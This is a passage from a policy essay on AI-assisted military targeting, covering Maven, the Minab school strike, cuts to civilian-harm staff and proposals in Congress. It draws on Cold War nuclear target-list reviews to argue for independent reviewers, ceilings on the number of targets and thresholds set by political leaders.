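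The other tool, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans material such as photographs, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians. An officer confirms or rejects each finding. This could help when the No Strike List is out of date. But the description of what the tools can do comes from Palantir's own engineers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports no test results.

A search of public information about the school at Minab might have caught the error in the American records. Since the strike, Central Command and Palantir have changed Maven to help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

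Maven still cannot remove a target by itself. That limit is sensible because an enemy could protect a real base by posting fake evidence of civilian life online. But it means a warning shortens the list only if a person acts on it, and no public figures show how often that happens.

Better checks could also lead to more strikes. In 2015, planners told David Deptula, a retired air force general, that getting approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that a strike would cause no collateral damage. If software gives commanders that assurance sooner, they may approve targets they would once have passed over. Strikes could then become safer on average but more frequent.

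Deptula doubts that these tools would help in a war with China, where planners might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An unnamed defense official told the magazine that speed makes war much riskier for civilians and that anything that might reduce the harm is worth considering. If Deptula is right, commanders would do without the checks in the war with the longest target list.

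The nearest thing to an independent evaluation is Shabibi's study of Somalia, which found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. The study covered early object-detection software, so it is weak evidence about newer tools built to find civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't know whether their tools are making things better or worse unless they assess the effects of operations that use AI. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. A military could run a fairly cheap test by giving the software an old target list with known errors, then counting how many errors it caught and how many valid targets it wrongly flagged.

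### Time for a second look

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a detailed case for using AI in military decisions beyond targeting. Their two proposals, for resupplying artillery and planning air strikes, are meant to add speed and capacity, not to shorten target lists. But parts of the air proposal could help planners remove targets.

Air planners lock the target list 36 hours before a day's missions begin. Adding a target after that is difficult, because one change can affect aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. Delivery companies already have software that replans quickly when an urgent package arrives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want similar software so that commanders can add urgent targets, but the same software could also help them drop a doubtful target the day before a strike.

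They also propose a single, current list for all commands to share. At present, headquarters often have to work from separate copies of the same spreadsheets. If one headquarters moves a target to the No Strike List, another that is still using an old copy may attack it anyway.

Allocating aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, which the software could cut to perhaps a few. A headquarters could use the time saved to review its targets or to attack sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may leave too little time and too few people for difficult judgments, and that staff may check less if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". They conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders implement and oversee the tools.

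### The analysts already knew

SAC's own analysts pointed out the excess in the Cold War lists, and the plan stayed the same. This is the strongest reason to doubt that any of these tools would have shortened the lists. AI might have produced the same finding sooner, but the analysts would still have lacked the power to act on it. The analyst whose 2019 note about Minab never reached the official database also lacked that power, as did the researchers whose work on fire damage Vice Admiral Colley canceled.

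The Pentagon has recently cut staff whose job was to look for such problems. A program launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians are in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence survived, but its staff fell from 40 to nine that year (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

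The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Two current officials told Turse that the center's staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led its harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, said the center had "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations". Bryant has reason to be bitter, but the current officials' account supports his complaint. An AI assistant can't help the center much if its staff aren't allowed to investigate the most important cases.

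Fast analysis could still greatly help officials who have authority and access but little time. Kistiakowsky had only three days to inspect the first SIOP, and the Joint Chiefs had one night to vote on it. With fast planning software and a copy of the data, they might have been able to offer the president a smaller plan.

Software could also shorten the review. Five reviewers spending 15 minutes on each of 12,500 targets, the number Butler found in the plan, would need about 78 working days. If software flagged a tenth of the list for having the weakest links to the guidance, possible duplicates or unusually many weapons, they could review those 1,250 targets in about eight days and a random sample of 300 of the others in another two. If all 300 were justified, the reviewers could be about 95 percent confident that no more than roughly 1 percent of the unflagged targets were unjustified.

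But outsiders would need to run the software themselves. If the planning staff decided how many weapons counted as unusual, it could make its own list look sound. Planners might also refuse to hand over the data, as SAC did with parts of the plan when Kissinger visited, so somebody with authority would still have to grant reviewers access. Easier analysis makes that access more valuable, but once reviewers have it, the calculations may be simple enough to do without AI, as they were when General Kehler explained the damage criteria to Obama's officials.

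### When a tool would shorten a list

A tool is most likely to shorten a target list if the person in charge wants it shorter and has stated an aim specific enough to rule targets out. It also helps if targets come off automatically unless somebody justifies keeping them by a set date. Without such a rule, it is easy to ignore a warning from the tool and leave the target on the list. Any correction also has to reach the official database, or the target may return the next time planners draw up a list.

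Reviewers need control over the weapons as well as the targets. In the tank example, nodal analysis frees six weapons. Under a capabilities plan, planners could use those six on three new targets, at two weapons each, and the plan would still have four targets and eight weapons. The attack might be more effective, but the requirement would fall only if somebody took the six weapons out of the plan.

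Commanders also have to be willing to work with a short list. In July 2026, Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to O'Connor. A government could take that as a reason to stop or to look for more targets. After Israel's army had exhausted a list of Hamas targets compiled over the years before the war in Gaza, it used AI to generate new ones and keep up the pace of strikes, according to a Washington Post investigation that Air & Space Forces Magazine cites.

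## What oversight covers AI targeting now, and what does the nuclear record suggest adding?

The United States regulates individual strikes in some detail and is starting to regulate the software that recommends targets. None of the main rules limits how many targets a command may put on its list.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | In force | Single strikes |
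| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | In force | Software in autonomous weapons |
| Civilian-harm policy | In force, with about a tenth of its staff | Planning and investigation of strikes |
| Defense act for fiscal 2026 | Law | Assessment of AI models |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law | Targeting software and its records |
| US political declaration of 2023 | Not legally binding | Development and use of software |
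| AI companies' terms | Contracts | Uses of one company's model |

### Weapons and single strikes

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. It requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the directive focuses on how operators choose and attack targets with these weapons. Maven recommends targets for a person to approve, so the directive mostly doesn't cover it.

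The directive's phrase about human judgment also lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can change the wording without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon may already have dropped the requirement in a January 2026 memo on adopting AI faster, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as existing policy in July, so the memo's effect is unclear.

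The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, whoever or whatever proposed the target. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take all feasible precautions, and not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers mostly apply these tests one attack at a time. If a command plans 10,000 attacks and expects each to kill one civilian, all 10,000 may be lawful as long as every target is valuable enough. Lawyers don't use these tests to judge whether the war required that many attacks. A separate body of law requires self-defense to be proportionate overall, but nobody can derive a number of targets from it.

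The duty to take precautions could limit the pace of a campaign. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), non-governmental organizations worry that AI-enabled operations move too fast for armies to take every feasible precaution. But slowing a campaign would not necessarily shorten its target list.

### The civilian-harm program

The Pentagon's civilian-harm program came closest to giving people outside the targeting staff a regular say before a strike. Congress ordered a policy on civilian harm in 2018, and the 2022 plan that followed listed more than 100 actions. The program's teams at the combatant commands mapped where civilians lived, challenged planners' assumptions, and assessed reports of harm after strikes. By the end of 2024 the program had hired more than 160 people, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's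 Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

The program has since shrunk to about 10 percent of that size. Several commands lost their whole teams. Turse found nine people left at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and it now has seven. Central Command's team went from about ten people to one while American forces carried out thousands of strikes in Iran.

By the White House's count, those forces hit about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days. One person working eight hours a day would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The team was never responsible for checking every target, but the command also struggled to follow up on reports of civilian harm, which was its job. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, and Cooper said it had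 not. Five days later, he testified that his staff had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and had matched only the Minab school to an American strike.

The Pentagon's Inspector General concluded that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the end of fiscal 2025. Elbridge Colby's policy office and the Secretary of the Army had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to abolish the center and rescind the policy, but federal law requires both. Colby argued that the center complied with the law because it still had full-time staff. The Inspector General answered that the law also gives the center specific tasks. Congress provided $11.6 million for the program in fiscal 2026, about 16 percent of what the Pentagon had once estimated it needed. The Pentagon's 2027 request appears to include no money for it.

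Even at full strength, the program dealt only with how strikes might harm civilians, so an unnecessary target in an empty desert would have been outside its remit. The program's decline also matters for the design of new oversight, because it shows that a law can keep an office open without keeping it staffed.

### What Congress did in 2026

The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The fiscal 2027 bill could go much further, and the House and Senate took different approaches to it.

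The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, including software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means matching weapons to targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Naming the types of software is sensible. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules for "AI" in general are too vague because a tool that nominates targets raises different problems from a weapon that attacks them.

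The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders be able to supervise and stop these systems, and the Pentagon would sort them into two tiers by how much human judgment they need. The bill also calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, and training in how to question or override the software. The Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

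Two of the Senate's requirements are relevant to studying the length of a target list. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, so a reviewer could trace why a target was on the list. It would also have to keep a repository of system failures and near misses. But the repository wouldn't help find unneeded targets, because software that correctly identifies 500 lawful targets the campaign doesn't need hasn't failed.

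Just Security's comparison of the Senate's proposals found that they do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations and largely neglect the early work of developing targets. Both affect the length of a target list more than the final decision to fire does. The U.S. House of Representatives printed a version of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December 2026, but it was not yet law.

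The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, also heard testimony on the subject on 16 September, at a hearing hosted by its co-chairs, James McGovern and Chris Smith (the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Unlike the committees that write defense law, the commission cannot amend bills. The witness list had five people, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

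Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The arithmetic of vetting suggests the same problem. The hearing has produced no new figures on how long American reviewers spend on a target.

### International declarations and company limits

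The 2023 US political declaration on responsible military use of AI covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. UN talks have long focused on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus has overshadowed uses of AI that may be more influential. They recommend practical guidance and training for users of decision support, along with international standards that could become binding.

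Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN discussions in June, says that human control should extend to "speed and scale" and stay within what users can mentally handle. This recommendation is the closest of the international proposals to a limit on the size of a target list.

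Limits set by AI companies have also had little effect on target lists. The dispute that got Anthropic barred from Pentagon work was partly about weapons that can identify and fire on targets, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, see the dispute as a fight over who decides the limits on military AI. But a rule against autonomous weapons still allows software to suggest a thousand targets for people to approve. The Pentagon can also replace a company that refuses. OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

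### A reviewer who can see the whole list

Franklin Miller found excess that nobody checking one target at a time would have noticed, because he could see the whole nuclear plan and had Cheney's backing. The equivalent for AI targeting would be a small team outside the command running the campaign. It would need access to the target list, the guidance behind it, the software's scores, and the settings people chose for the software.

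That design is an inference from Cheney's review, but others have proposed parts of it. The Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security provided for an "independent reviewing authority", but agencies had wide discretion to waive the safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Just Security's article on the Inspector General's findings suggests moving the civilian protection center from the army to the Joint Staff, where it could support the commands more directly.

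Congress could also ask better questions. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions about AI targeting for members to put to Pentagon officials. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* suggests following the military's own targeting cycle, which begins with the commander's objectives and guidance, a good place to ask what the target list is for. But members who can't see the target list will depend on the Pentagon's answers, as GAO's auditors did in 1991.

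Secrecy is a serious objection to outside review, because a current target list can expose spies and intercepted communications, and an enemy who obtained it would know what to move. But a few cleared officials can examine a list without publishing it, as Miller's team did with one of the most secret plans the country had. They would still need military expertise, since an outsider may not see why a relay station matters. Miller worked with Joint Staff officers, and a new team could borrow targeting officers from another command.

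A reviewer's independence is harder to secure. The Trump administration dismissed the Pentagon's Inspector General, and the successor's earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts. The office still published a very critical report on the civilian-harm program. Colby rejected some of its main recommendations, so the lack of anyone above him who wanted to act on the findings was a bigger problem than the reviewer's honesty. Congress could at least make it harder to leave the reviewer without staff by funding specific positions, as Just Security recommends for the civilian-harm program.

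### Making political leaders choose the threshold

General Kehler let Obama's officials choose how likely the nuclear plan had to be to destroy a target. With AI targeting, civilian leaders could set the minimum confidence level at which the software proposes a person or building as a target. They would need to see how many correct and mistaken entries each level adds to the list. This proposal is also an inference from the nuclear record.

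Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive a ban on autonomous weapons used without appropriate human judgment, but only in extraordinary circumstances and if the system's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole, while Michael Klare considered the exceptions very strict. For target lists, an error-rate test has another weakness, which is that it doesn't limit the total number of errors. If a human staff nominates 100 targets and gets 10 wrong, software with the same error rate that nominates 2,000 will get 200 wrong. Leaders therefore need to see the number of errors as well as the rate.

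Political control won't necessarily make the threshold stricter. A leader who wants quick results may choose a looser setting than the officers would, and Israeli officers described pressure from above for more targets. But the choice would be on record with a name attached, and Congress could ask about it.

Commanders may reasonably object that a battle can change before a civilian in Washington responds. Leaders could set the threshold before a campaign and let commanders tighten it on their own authority, but require recorded approval to loosen it. A threshold may also be technically difficult to apply, because a system that merges many kinds of intelligence may not have one score that means the same thing for a tank, a warehouse and a person.

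In that case leaders could set a standard of evidence. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs have introduced a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If each check took one person an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 people an eight-hour day. A non-AI source can also be wrong, as the outdated database behind the Minab strike was. The rule would work better if the second source had to be recent and separate from the data the software used.

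### Separating vetting from output

SAC's commander directed the staff that wrote the nuclear target list and also ran the forces that would gain from a longer one. A modern targeting staff has a similar conflict if it checks its own targets and its superiors judge it by how many it produces. The nuclear record suggests that the people who vet targets should report to someone else and get no credit for approvals.

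Ordinary planning already provides some of this separation by accident. Clark points out that involving many planners with different expertise creates checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 would remove many of those checks, even if nobody intended it. The civilian-harm program's teams for challenging assumptions provided similar checks before the cuts.

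The Senate's proposed training in how to override software would help. So would a bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton directing the Pentagon to study how AI affects its users' skills and performance. But an officer who has learned to reject bad recommendations may still approve them if rejections hurt their career.

Separate vetting takes skilled analysts away from looking for enemy missile launchers. It can also make reviewers too cautious if superiors blame them only for bad approvals, since they then have good reason to reject any target that looks difficult. The command could mix 25 valid and 25 invalid test targets into each reviewer's work and count both kinds of mistake, so that approving everything or rejecting everything would produce 25 errors.

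### Reviewing the list before a war

The need for speed is a weak objection to reviewing fixed targets in peacetime, since Central Command had decades to check its Iranian list. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Reviewing that many at two hours each would take about 26,000 hours, or a year's work for 13 people. For each target, the reviewers could ask what the campaign would fail to achieve without striking it, which hardly anyone has time to ask once the war starts.

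An expiry date would make the review harder to ignore. A target that nobody had rechecked within, say, two years could stay in the database, but commanders could not strike it until somebody checked it again. The software would have to block the strike, not just display a warning, because commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on Minab. Planners may object that a war could begin with half the list expired. That would be a real problem, but mostly for a command that had neglected its list, and planners could recheck urgent targets first.

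Mobile targets don't fit this schedule, since a launcher may move within an hour. For these, reviewers could check a random sample of each week's nominations to see whether each was correct and served the campaign's aim. The review would come too late to stop those strikes, but it could show by the second week that a threshold was too loose.

A regular review could also remove restrictions that have become unnecessary. Bill Bender, a retired air force general, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves. A fixed review date would partly address that concern.

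The successful nuclear reviews took place in calmer times. An official would find it much harder to argue for deleting targets during a war, while missiles were landing on American bases.

### A fixed ceiling

McNamara's production limit was the one Cold War restraint that held while Soviet forces were growing. A similar ceiling for AI targeting could limit the number of targets a command nominates each day. The most defensible ceiling would be the number the available reviewers can check, which for the 25 reviewers in the earlier example would be 100 a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 would need ten times as many reviewers or would have to order less checking and take responsibility for that.

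No proposal in Congress sets such a number, although setting one would be one way to meet Human Rights Watch's demand that scale stay within users' mental capacities. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the less rigid request that the person approving an attack have enough time and information.

The military usually resists restrictions on pace. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles as one place where AI gives an advantage. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepts that AI can process information faster than any human team, but argues that errors and excessive trust are most dangerous when decisions are fast. The two points apply to different targets. A daily ceiling of a hundred targets would need an exemption for immediate threats,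 such as a missile launcher about to fire, but not for a steel mill, which can wait until another day.

Commanders could also get around a ceiling. When McNamara limited the number of missiles, the air force put more warheads on each one. If a rule limited "targets", planners could list a compound of 13 buildings as one target, so the rule would have to count aimpoints. They might also treat the ceiling as a quota and fill it every day. These are good reasons to try the other measures first.

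### A ban on AI for nuclear targeting

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons by banning the use of AI in nuclear targeting. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee adopted a ban on AI in launch decisions but left out the targeting ban.

The military case for speed is weakest here, because nuclear planners have months to choose fixed targets. The loss of speed under a ban would therefore do little harm, and the ban would keep software from adding targets faster than anyone questions them. But depending on how the law defined targeting, it could also stop planners from using AI to find duplicates or to work out a complete plan with lower damage criteria. The Cold War lists suggest a narrower rule, under which software could propose removing a target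 from the nuclear plan or assigning fewer weapons to it, but only a person could propose adding one.
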